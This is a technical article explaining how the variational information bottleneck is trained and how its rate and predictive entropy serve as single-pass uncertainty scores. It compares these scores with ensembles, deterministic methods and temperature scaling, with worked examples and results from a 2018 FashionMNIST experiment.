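# Variational information bottleneck regularisation and single-pass uncertainty in neural networks

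## Single-pass uncertainty and how it is measured

Single-pass uncertainty estimation aims to produce, in one run of a neural network, both a prediction and a usable measure of how far to trust it. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) is one way to get such a measure. It trains a classifier to predict labels from noisy internal features while penalising the information those features carry about the input. The same penalty, computed for one new input, can serve as an uncertainty score. Researchers disagree about whether reducing this information improves or worsens the score, and the answer depends partly on how the score is tested.

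A separate uncertainty score is needed because an ordinary classifier can assign a high probability to one class even when the input is unlike its training data. These probabilities usually come from a softmax function, which exponentiates the network's raw class scores (the logits) and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on other inputs. The top digit received an average probability of 91% on random noise and 92% on printed characters.

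The exponential in the softmax is part of the cause. If nine classes tie and the tenth leads them by three logits, the tenth gets 69% of the probability, and with a lead of five it gets 94%. The softmax also compares the classes only with one another. An input can be far from every digit the network has seen and still fall clearly on one side of the boundaries between them.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network, a common kind whose units replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function (plus a constant) inside each. If almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually stays in one region that extends to infinity. There the gap between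 the top logit and the rest grows without limit, and the top probability tends to 1. The theorem assumes only that no two classes have identical coefficients in a region. It does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, but in practice networks can also be highly confident on unfamiliar images. A network trained to recognise the ten kinds of object in the CIFAR-10 photographs had an average confidence of 80% on pictures of house numbers, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10 test images. Hein and colleagues also proved that a network built from radial basis functions, whose outputs fade with distance from the training points, instead approaches equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

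### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data. If a photograph is too blurred to tell a cat from a dog, for example, more training pictures will not remove the doubt. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance about the right model, and more data can in principle reduce it. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog network that receives a picture of a bird. The picture may be sharp, but it belongs to a different task, and the network's training did not determine how it should respond.

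The bird is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data. OOD inputs are called "near" when they resemble the training data and "far" when they do not. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of model and the features it uses.

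### Several runs or one

The standard way to detect epistemic uncertainty is to compare several predictions. A deep ensemble does this with networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the training data determines the answer. Elsewhere, little constrains their predictions, so disagreement between them indicates uncertainty. Ensembles commonly use five networks, which require five times the computation for training and prediction and five times the storage of a single network.

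Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train than an ensemble of separately trained networks because it needs only one network, but it still needs several runs per input. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing so at test time and measures how much the predictions vary across runs of the same input. Gillis and Trappenberg report that it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. They adopt the explanation that the networks produced by switching off different units all sit close to one solution, whereas separately trained networks reach different ones.

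A single-pass method aims to give comparable warnings from one run of the main network, which matters when a system has little time or computing power per decision. Deterministic uncertainty methods (DUMs) keep the weights fixed and estimate uncertainty from an input's position in feature space. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) measures the distance to the centre of each class. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training features and treats low density as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. A related method, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), limits how much each layer can distort distances and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from its training data. All of these methods fail when the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones,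 a problem called feature collapse.

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that deep ensembles still give the best uncertainty estimates. They find that single-pass methods recover much of that quality when the design suits the task, but miss the part that comes from disagreement between distinct solutions. They rate DUQ, DDU and a third method of the same family "high" for OOD detection, the same rating as ensembles. These ratings are qualitative judgements based on studies with different networks and datasets, and the main evidence for the three methods' "high" rating is the paper that introduced DDU.

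### Three tests of an uncertainty score

Calibration concerns the probabilities themselves. A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence turn out right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin b weighted by its share of the N predictions:

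ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then makes another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.05. The ECE can change with the choice of confidence bins.

An uncertainty score is good at predicting mistakes if it ranks wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones, so that a system can pass the doubtful cases to a person. Good calibration does not guarantee this ranking. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and attaches 80% confidence to every prediction has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence is useless for picking out its errors. Conversely, halving every confidence spoils a classifier's calibration but does not change the ranking.

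OOD detection separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, whether or not the classifier gets the familiar ones right. Detecting mistakes and detecting OOD inputs can therefore require different scores for the same input. For example, a badly smudged digit from the test set should score high as a likely mistake but low as an unfamiliar input.

Both ranking tasks commonly use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, twenty familiar images might have the whole numbers from 1 to 20 as their uncertainty scores, and four unfamiliar images might have scores of 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. Of the 80 possible pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image, the unfamiliar image has the higher score in 12 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 70, so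 the AUROC is 70/80, or 0.875.

The false positive rate at 95% true positives is instead measured at a single threshold. If familiar images are the positives, the threshold is set to accept 95% of them, and the rate is the share of unfamiliar images that are also accepted. In the example, a cut-off at 19 accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar images and two of the four unfamiliar ones, a false positive rate of 50%. The rate changes if the unfamiliar images are the positives. Detecting 95% of four images means detecting all four, which also flags eight of the twenty familiar images, a false positive rate of 40%. The AUROC is 0.875 either way, provided the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels.

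A score can have a fairly high AUROC and still perform poorly at a particular threshold. On the house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.850 with plain softmax confidence, but a cut-off that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Softmax confidence can also rank inputs usefully when its values are misleading as probabilities. The digit classifier that gave noise a confidence of 91% still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits generally scored higher. Softmax confidence therefore remains the baseline that other scores need to improve on.

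The result depends considerably on the choice of unfamiliar data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. Its confidence separated tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.80, but weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers, with an AUROC of only 0.61. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, describes detecting unfamiliar data that resembles the training data (near-OOD) as substantially harder than detecting data that differs more clearly (far-OOD), and as underrepresented in standard benchmarks.

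*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared eighteen methods on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using the same type of underlying network for each, and found that results on the three tests were only weakly correlated. Across methods and ways of computing their scores, performance at ranking mistakes correlated at only 0.09 with calibration and −0.25 with OOD detection, while calibration and OOD detection correlated at 0.24. The Mahalanobis method, which measures distance to the training classes in feature space, came first at OOD detection and last at ranking mistakes. Its lead in OOD detection deserves less weight because it was tuned on the same kind and severity of image corruption as the test used, and the advantage vanished at the next severity level.

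DDU came last at OOD detection in that benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.675, even though the survey rated it highly. However, the survey's reference tests mostly pair one dataset with another, while Mucsányi and colleagues used corrupted ImageNet images as OOD inputs. They also found that the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted the ranking on ImageNet for nine of thirteen tasks. A claim that a single-pass method "detects OOD inputs" therefore means little unless the test data is specified.

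### Entropy, divergence and the information bottleneck

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

H(Y) = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Ten equally likely classes have an entropy of about 3.32 bits. Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

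The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_z p(z) log [p(z) / q(z)]

For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, and it is not symmetric. For example, it is 0.53 bits from a 90/10 split to a 50/50 split and 0.74 bits in the other direction.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an input X and the features Z that a network computes from it,

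I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = Σ_x p(x) KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the features are known. The second form is an average over inputs, and each input's term measures how far its feature distribution is from the overall one.

Ensemble methods already use these quantities to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the members' predictions, taken as aleatoric, plus the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, taken as epistemic. If two networks each give probability 1 to a different class, their average is 50/50 and the full bit of entropy is epistemic. If both predict 50/50, the full bit is aleatoric. In practice, the separation is less clean. Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two parts on ImageNet for all twelve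 methods to which they applied the formula. An ordinary softmax classifier gives only one prediction per input, so a single-pass method has to estimate epistemic uncertainty another way.

The information bottleneck began as a theory of compression. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted to define the relevant part of a signal. A transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the recording, yet it can keep everything about the words. What counts as relevant depends on a second variable, Y, here the words and in a classifier the label. The method looks for features Z, computed from X alone, that keep information about Y and discard the rest of X:

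maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

The weight β ≥ 0 sets the penalty for each bit that the features retain about the input. Consider four equally likely pictures, two of cats and two of dogs, labelled by species. Features that identify the exact picture carry two bits about the input X and one about the label Y, so they score 1 − 2β. Features that record only the species carry one bit about each and score 1 − β, while features that are the same for every picture score 0. Recording only the species therefore scores highest when β is between 0 and 1, but above 1 it is best to discard all information, including the label.

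Papers differ on where they put β. Tishby and colleagues minimised I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), in which a larger β means more detail and less compression. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) uses the form above, in which a larger β means stronger compression. The two forms express the same trade-off, and one β is the reciprocal of the other (lecture slides in Northeastern Datalab's *Information Bottleneck*), so 0.01 in one form corresponds to 100 in the other.

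Neither form is easy to apply to a deep network. Calculating mutual information requires p(z), the distribution of features over all possible inputs, and exact calculation is practical mainly when the variables are discrete or jointly Gaussian. Alemi and colleagues introduced a variational version that replaces both information terms with bounds that gradient descent can optimise.

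## How the information penalty is trained and turned into an uncertainty score

Alemi and colleagues bound the two information terms in the bottleneck objective using an encoder and a decoder. The encoder p(z|x) turns an input X into a probability distribution over features Z, and the decoder q(y|z) predicts the label Y from a sample of those features. A simple reference distribution r(z) stands in for p(z), the overall distribution of features. Logarithms below are natural, so information is in nats unless stated otherwise.

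### From mutual information to a loss

The derivation assumes that the encoder receives the input but not the label. The joint distribution is then p(x) p(y|x) p(z|x), and the choice of encoder settles everything else, including the ideal decoder:

p(y|z) = ∫ p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) dx / p(z)

The integral runs over all inputs, so a second network, q(y|z), has to approximate the result. With E for the average over inputs, labels and feature samples, the information that the features carry about the label is

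I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)]

A KL divergence is never negative, so log q(y|z) cannot be larger on average than log p(y|z). Putting the actual decoder in place of the ideal one gives a lower bound:

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)]

The label entropy H(Y) depends only on how common each label is, so it doesn't affect training. The other term is the negative of an ordinary classifier's cross-entropy loss. The gap between the two sides of the bound is the average KL divergence from the ideal decoder to the actual one, and it shrinks as the decoder improves.

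*Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (Kirsch, Lyle and Gal, 2020) shows that the cross-entropy also limits the error rate. If the model samples each label from the decoder's probabilities, its error on the training data is at most 1 − e^(−C), where C is the cross-entropy. For example, a cross-entropy of 0.1 nats limits the error to about 9.5%.

In *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck*, Wieczorek and Roth (2020) point out that a model that generates the label from the features Z implicitly assumes that Z contains everything in the input X that matters for the label. Combining this with the original assumption, that Z depends on the label only through X, can rule out many joint distributions. They show that the bound holds without the original assumption, so the loss can stay the same. Without that assumption, I(Z;Y) exceeds the bound by two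 further non-negative terms, which measure how strongly Z and the label still depend on each other once X is known.

For the information about the input, r(z) takes the place of p(z), and the result is an upper bound:

I(X;Z) = E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z))] ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

Any r(z) gives a valid bound, although a poor choice gives a loose one. Subtracting β times this upper bound from the lower bound on I(Z;Y) gives a lower bound on the whole bottleneck objective. Reversing the sign, dropping H(Y) and averaging over the N training examples turns it into a loss to minimise:

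J = (1/N) Σ_n { E_z[−log q(y_n|z)] + β KL(p(z|x_n) ‖ r(z)) }

The network trains like any other classifier, with one added penalty. Later variants keep the same construction. *Hyper-VIB* (2025), a version for communication systems, for example, uses both bounds and a standard Gaussian for r(z).

### What the rate measures

The KL divergence in the penalty is called the rate. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) explain the name in terms of data compression in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*. If the most efficient code for features drawn from r(z) is used for features drawn from p(z|x), the rate is the number of extra bits needed because of the mismatch. An input needs few extra bits if its features are typical of r(z), and many if they fall where r(z) has low density.

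The average rate is more than a measure of information about the input. For any single feature sample,

log [p(z|x) / r(z)] = log [p(z|x) / p(z)] + log [p(z) / r(z)]

and averaging over inputs and samples gives

E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))] = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z))

*Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations* (2018) contains the line-by-line proof, and *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) credits the decomposition to Hoffman and Johnson. The last term depends only on the overall distribution of the features. Training can therefore lower the penalty either by discarding information about the input or by moving that distribution towards r(z).

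The difference between these two effects can be large. If r(z) is a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) over a single feature, an encoder that gives every input a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 has a rate of 4.5 nats, even though the feature carries no information about the input. With two equally likely inputs, encoded with means of 3 and −3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the feature identifies the input almost perfectly and so carries one bit (0.69 nats), but the average rate is 6.31 nats. Moving the means to 1 and −1 cuts the rate to 2.31 nats with practically no loss of information, because the two distributions still barely overlap.

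The bound is exact only when r(z) equals p(z) (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*), and a fixed Gaussian rarely meets this condition. If r(z) has trainable parameters, the penalty also moves r(z) towards the average of the training inputs' feature distributions, which *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) describes as their centroid. The learned r(z) then summarises the training data, and the rate measures how far an input's feature distribution is from r(z).

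Zhang and colleagues also split the information term itself. When they group inputs by label,

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

where I(X;Z|Y) is the detail that distinguishes inputs of the same class. In the earlier example of two cat and two dog pictures, this is the extra bit that identifies the exact picture. Substituting this into the bottleneck objective gives (1 − β) I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y). With β = 0.01, a nat of label information earns 0.99 and a nat of within-class detail costs 0.01. The ideal objective thus always favours removing differences within a class, provided that the label remains predictable. Such differences might also be what marks an input as unusual, which is one source of the dispute over compression.

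### Gaussian features and the training step

To apply the loss, one has to choose an encoder distribution that is easy to sample from and easy to compare with r(z). For handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues used 256 features, each with its own Gaussian distribution. The encoder has 512 outputs per image. Half are the means μ, and the other half pass through the softplus function, log(1 + e^a), which makes them positive so that they can serve as standard deviations σ. The decoder is a single linear layer followed by a softmax, and r(z) is N(0, I), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction. The rate then has a closed form:

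KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) = ½ Σ_k (μ_k² + σ_k² − 1 − log σ_k²)

The cross-entropy term still requires random samples of z, and this seems to block gradient descent, which needs to know how the loss would change if μ and σ changed slightly. The reparameterization trick solves this by drawing the randomness separately. For each feature, the program draws a number ε_k from a standard Gaussian and sets

z_k = μ_k + σ_k ε_k

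With ε_k held fixed, z_k is a deterministic function of the encoder's outputs, μ_k and σ_k. Raising μ_k raises z_k by the same amount, and raising σ_k changes z_k by ε_k times that amount. Gradients can therefore flow from the decoder's loss back into the encoder.

One training step runs the encoder on a batch of images, draws one ε for each feature of each image, runs the decoder on the resulting z, and adds β times the closed-form rate to the cross-entropy. One sample per image is enough because its gradient is correct on average. When r(z) is too complicated for the rate to have a closed form, the same sample can also be used to estimate the rate.

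Training averages the log loss over samples, whereas prediction averages the decoder's probabilities. If two samples give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average log loss is 0.40 nats, but their average probability is 0.7, which has a log loss of 0.36 nats. Kirsch and colleagues show that the average log loss is always at least as large as the log loss of the averaged prediction, so minimising it in training also limits the prediction's loss.

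The slope of the rate with respect to μ_k is μ_k, so the penalty pulls each mean towards zero in proportion to its distance from zero. The slope with respect to σ_k is σ_k − 1/σ_k, so the penalty also pushes each standard deviation towards 1, very strongly when σ_k is close to 0. The cross-entropy usually has the opposite effect, because the decoder can tell classes apart more easily when their means are far apart and their noise is small. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

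Alemi and colleagues illustrated this with a two-feature version, drawing the feature distributions of 1,000 test digits as ellipses. As β increased, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them. At an intermediate β, ellipses from the same class overlapped heavily while the classes stayed mostly apart, so it was hard to tell which image had produced a given z but still easy to tell which digit the image showed. A still larger β merged the classes.

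### Why the features need noise

Without noise, the penalty would not measure anything useful. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) reviews a theorem about networks whose features are a fixed function of the input. If the inputs vary continuously and the activation functions are smooth and strictly increasing, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every setting of the weights. A real number has unlimited digits, so even a small layer can record the whole input in tiny differences between feature values.

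Treating the training set as a finite list of possible inputs makes the information finite, but it still does not work as a penalty. As long as the network gives each of n distinct images different features, I(X;Z) is log n whatever the weights are, which is 11.0 nats (15.9 bits) for 60,000 images. A constant penalty has zero gradient, so it does not affect gradient descent.

Rounding the features into bins produces a number that changes during training. But according to *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (Adilova, Geiger and Fischer, 2023), this number depends heavily on the bin size and mostly reflects how tightly the features cluster.

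Penalising the entropy of noise-free features fails for a related reason. The entropy used for continuous features has no lower limit, and a network can reduce it simply by shrinking the features. Dividing every feature by 1,000 lowers the entropy by 6.9 nats per feature, yet a decoder with weights 1,000 times larger makes the same predictions. In a small experiment, Kirsch and colleagues found that reducing the entropy of noise-free features did not affect training error until limited numerical precision began to matter. Once they added Gaussian noise of a fixed size, the error rose as the entropy approached its minimum, because the noise hid the differences between the shrunken features.

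Adilova and colleagues proved that ordinary dropout, which switches units off at random, leaves I(X;Z) infinite unless it almost always blocks the signal completely. A finite set of on-off patterns cannot blur a continuous input. Gaussian noise can blur it by spreading each input's features over a region that overlaps with the regions of other inputs. The more these regions overlap, the less information remains. VIB adds Gaussian noise and lets the encoder set its size for each input and feature.

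The amount of noise that survives training depends on β. As β approaches 0, little counteracts the decoder loss, which favours precise features. Alemi and colleagues observed that the standard deviations then tend towards 0 and the network becomes nearly deterministic. The rate grows slowly but without limit. Once σ is small, halving it adds about 0.69 nats, or one bit, per feature, so halving it in all 256 features adds about 256 bits. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) describes the same pattern for the information itself, which diverges logarithmically with the scale of the noise and linearly with the number of features. On ImageNet, a β of 0 corresponded to more than 10,000 bits per image and a β of 0.01 to about 45.

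### Scoring one input

The trained network can produce a prediction and two uncertainty scores for a new input x:

1. Run the encoder once to get the means μ(x) and standard deviations σ(x).
2. Compute the rate from the closed-form expression.
3. Draw S samples, z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, and run the decoder on each.
4. Average the decoder's outputs to get the predicted probabilities, p̂(y|x) = (1/S) Σ_s q(y|z_s).
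5. Compute the entropy of the average, H = −Σ_y p̂(y|x) log p̂(y|x).

Alemi and colleagues used 12 samples in the original digit experiments. *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and Dillon, 2018), the first study of VIB as a source of uncertainty scores, found that a few dozen samples gave predictions with little random variation. Its r(z) was a learned mixture of 200 Gaussians, for which the rate has no closed form. In such cases, step 2 can instead average log p(z|x) − log r(z) over the samples from step 3.

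The procedure counts as single-pass because the encoder, which performs most of the computation, runs once. In the digit network, one run of the encoder takes about 2.4 million multiplications and one run of the decoder takes 2,560, so thirty samples add about 3% to the computation. Monte Carlo dropout usually repeats the whole network for each sample. The advantage would shrink if the noise entered at an early layer or the decoder were a deep network. When the rate has a closed form, someone who needs only that score can skip the sampling.

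Entropy measures uncertainty about the label. It is high when the decoder's predictions for the samples are uncertain, and also when the samples fall on different sides of a class boundary, because confident but conflicting predictions average to an uncertain one.

The 2018 study compares these samples to an ensemble of decoder predictions. The comparison is limited because all the samples come from one encoder and one decoder with fixed weights. Their disagreement reflects the noise that the encoder assigns to the input, so drawing more samples cannot replace the disagreement between separately trained networks.

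The rate does not depend directly on the label. It compares the input's features with r(z), which acts as a rough density model of the training data in feature space. If every input had the same standard deviations, the rate under N(0, I) would rank inputs only by the distance of their means from the origin, much as some deterministic methods rank them by distance from a class centre. When the standard deviations vary, they also affect the score. The features from those deterministic methods could not be scored this way, because a single point has an infinite KL divergence from any Gaussian.

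An input can have high entropy but a low rate, or the reverse. In the 2018 study, which used small pictures of clothing, the network gave some items a low rate but split its predictions between two classes. It classified a handbag with an unusually long handle confidently but gave it a high rate. An ordinary softmax classifier provides only entropy as a warning.

### A worked example

Suppose a network with two features uses N(0, I) as r(z) and classifies inputs into two equally common classes. It encodes typical inputs of the first class with means (1, 0) and those of the second with means (−1, 0), always with standard deviations of 0.5. The ideal decoder for these features gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−8z₁)), where z₁ is the first feature.

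For a typical input of the first class, the first feature contributes ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 nats to the rate, since −log 0.25 is 1.386. The second contributes ½(0 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.32 nats, so the total is 1.14. About 0.63 nats of this is information about the input (here, its class), and about 0.50 comes from the mismatch between p(z) and r(z). The table gives the scores for this input and three others.

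| Means | Standard deviations | Rate (nats) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.22 |
| (4, 0) | 0.5 | 8.64 | about 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Like the long-handled handbag, the input at (4, 0) lies far from the training features but well inside the first class's region, so its rate is high and its entropy is low. The input at (0, 0) with standard deviations of 0.5 lies halfway between the classes. Its entropy is the maximum for two classes, but its rate is lower than that of a typical training input.

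The last row shows a weakness of the rate. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar input exactly N(0, I) as its feature distribution, the input's rate is 0, the lowest possible value, and it looks more familiar than the training data. Training inputs cannot all have a rate of 0, because their features have to contain information about the label. Their average rate is at least I(X;Z), which is at least I(Z;Y). For ten equally common classes that the features identify perfectly, the average rate is at least 2.30 nats. A rule that flags only high rates will therefore miss an input about which the encoder provides no information.

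Entropy can cover part of this gap. If r(z) is close to p(z) and the decoder is close to ideal, averaging the decoder's outputs over N(0, I) gives the overall class frequencies, so the entropy is at its maximum when the classes are equally common. But a user who relies on entropy cannot distinguish the unfamiliar input from a familiar but ambiguous one, as the last two rows of the table show.

An unfamiliar input's rate can fall even when the encoder responds sensibly to it. *Density-Informed VAE (DiVAE)* (2025) concerns variational autoencoders, which resemble VIB but reconstruct the input instead of predicting a label. It treats both a larger KL divergence from the reference distribution and a broader feature distribution as desirable on unfamiliar inputs. These can conflict. If the means stay at (1, 0) while the standard deviations increase from 0.5 to 1, the rate falls from 1.14 to 0.50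 nats. With the wider distribution, the means would have to lie more than 1.5 units from the origin for the rate to exceed that of a typical training input.

VIB is also vulnerable to feature collapse. For example, if the encoder maps an unfamiliar input to means of (1, 0) and standard deviations of 0.5, both scores match those of an ordinary member of the first class.

The derivation of the loss does not rule out any of these cases. Its bounds apply to averages over the training distribution, and the loss has no term for inputs outside that distribution. Whether unfamiliar inputs receive high rates depends on how the encoder behaves on inputs unlike its training data, which only experiments can determine.

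## The case that compression improves uncertainty

Supporters of compression argue that networks are overconfident and detect OOD inputs poorly because they keep too much information about their training data. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) defines an ideal amount, the minimum necessary information, as the point where I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z). The features Z then contain everything that the input X reveals about the label Y and nothing more. For ten equally common classes with unambiguous labels, this amount is 2.30 nats (3.32 bits).

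### Why discarding detail might help

One argument is that compressed features overfit less. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of a hundred kinds of object. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the test images got worse. They argue that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, so it ends up overconfident.

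VIB penalises this extra confidence. To produce it, the encoder has to move the classes further apart or shrink the noise, and either change usually raises the rate. Larger decoder weights don't avoid the penalty where the classes overlap, because they amplify the noise as well.

The argument also has some theoretical support. Fischer cites a result by Shamir and colleagues that the gap between the information measured on N training examples and the true information is of order 2^I/√N, where I is the measured I(X;Z) in bits. Each extra bit doubles this estimate, and offsetting that takes four times as much data. With 60,000 examples and ignoring constants, the estimate is about 0.04 at 3.32 bits but exceeds 1 at about 8 bits, so the result is of little use for networks that keep dozens of bits.

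Fischer also trained networks on clothing pictures with random labels, so the networks could fit them only by memorising individual examples. Ordinary networks began to memorise the labels after about 40 passes through the data. VIB networks with β above about 0.0025 had learned nothing after 100 passes. However, memorising would still lower the VIB loss, because each training picture has one fixed label. The result therefore probably reflects how hard it is to train a noisy network on such labels.

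Another argument is that averaging the decoder's predictions over several feature samples works like a small ensemble, because it softens predictions that depend on the exact feature values.

The last argument is that, as a density model, VIB's r(z) only has to cover the few features that the classifier uses. A density model of the raw clothing pictures would have to cover 784 pixels, and even generative models can assign a higher likelihood to a different dataset than to their own training data.

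### Temperature scaling, the simpler alternative

Any claim for VIB has to be compared with temperature scaling, which changes an ordinary classifier after training. It divides every logit f by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p(y|x) = exp(f_y/T) / Σ_k exp(f_k/T)

If one class's logit is five higher than those of nine other classes, which are tied, its softmax probability is 94% at temperature T = 1, 58% at T = 2 and 10.5% at T = 100. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

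Calibration uses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training. Guo and colleagues found that this cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which applies a full matrix to the logits, raised the ECE to 25.49% because it has far more parameters and overfits the validation data. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) describe temperature scaling as still the most popular calibration method and prove that it is the only linear transformation of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

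OOD detection uses much higher temperatures than calibration does. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combined temperature scaling with a small change to each input image to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a temperature of 1,000 works well without tuning.

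A high temperature helps because it undoes the effect of the exponential. When T is large, the entropy of the prediction over K classes is approximately

H ≈ log K − V/(2T²)

where V is the variance of the logits across the classes. Ranking inputs by entropy then amounts to ranking them by how widely their logits spread. Familiar inputs tend to produce widely spread logits, and the differences remain visible even among inputs whose ordinary softmax probabilities are all close to 1.

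### The 2018 experiment

Alemi and colleagues tested VIB's uncertainty scores in 2018 on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. The encoder was a small wide residual network, which has many channels per layer and shortcuts that carry signals past groups of layers. It mapped each picture to a three-dimensional Gaussian whose dimensions could be correlated. r(z) was a learned mixture of 200 such Gaussians, and the decoder was a mixture of five softmax classifiers. The baseline connected the same type of residual network directly to an ordinary softmax classifier.

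The two networks were almost equally accurate, at 92.8% for VIB and 92.9% for the baseline. To check calibration, Alemi and colleagues sorted the predictions into 20 bins and plotted the accuracy in each. The baseline was overconfident, while the VIB network's accuracy followed its confidence more closely.

This does not establish that limiting information caused the improvement, because neither network had any other regularisation, which made the baseline easy to beat. Guo and colleagues found that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also improves calibration, and that calibration keeps improving as the penalty increases past the value that is best for accuracy.

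The OOD detection tests measured how well the networks separated FashionMNIST test images from random noise, MNIST's handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST images flipped horizontally or vertically. Flipped images are harder to detect because flipping preserves brightness, texture and every other property that does not depend on orientation. The table gives the AUROC for each score, and its last row covers separating wrong predictions from right ones on ordinary test images.

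| Task | Baseline entropy | Baseline entropy, T = 100 | VIB entropy | VIB rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.976 |
| MNIST digits | 0.732 | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.927 |
| Horizontal flips | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.657 | 0.687 |
| Vertical flips | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.897 |
| Mistakes | 0.913 | 0.747 | 0.912 | 0.847 |

The rate beat the unmodified baseline on all four OOD tests. Its clearest success was on MNIST, where the false positive rate at 95% true positives was 27.3%, against 41.9% for the baseline at T = 100 and 78.4% without temperature scaling. Temperature scaling had the higher AUROC on noise and vertical flips, although its false positive rate on vertical flips was slightly higher (38.5% against 34.4%). Alemi and colleagues say that temperature scaling also improved the VIB network, but they do not give those results.

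No score did well on horizontal flips, and for many of these pictures none should, because a mirrored T-shirt still looks like an ordinary one. The rate rose markedly only for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, which nearly always point left in the original pictures.

VIB did not improve the detection of mistakes. Its entropy detected them as well as the baseline's did, and its rate was clearly worse. Alemi and colleagues consider the tie unsurprising because if the networks had a clear signal that separated right predictions from wrong ones, they should have learned during training to use it to make better predictions.

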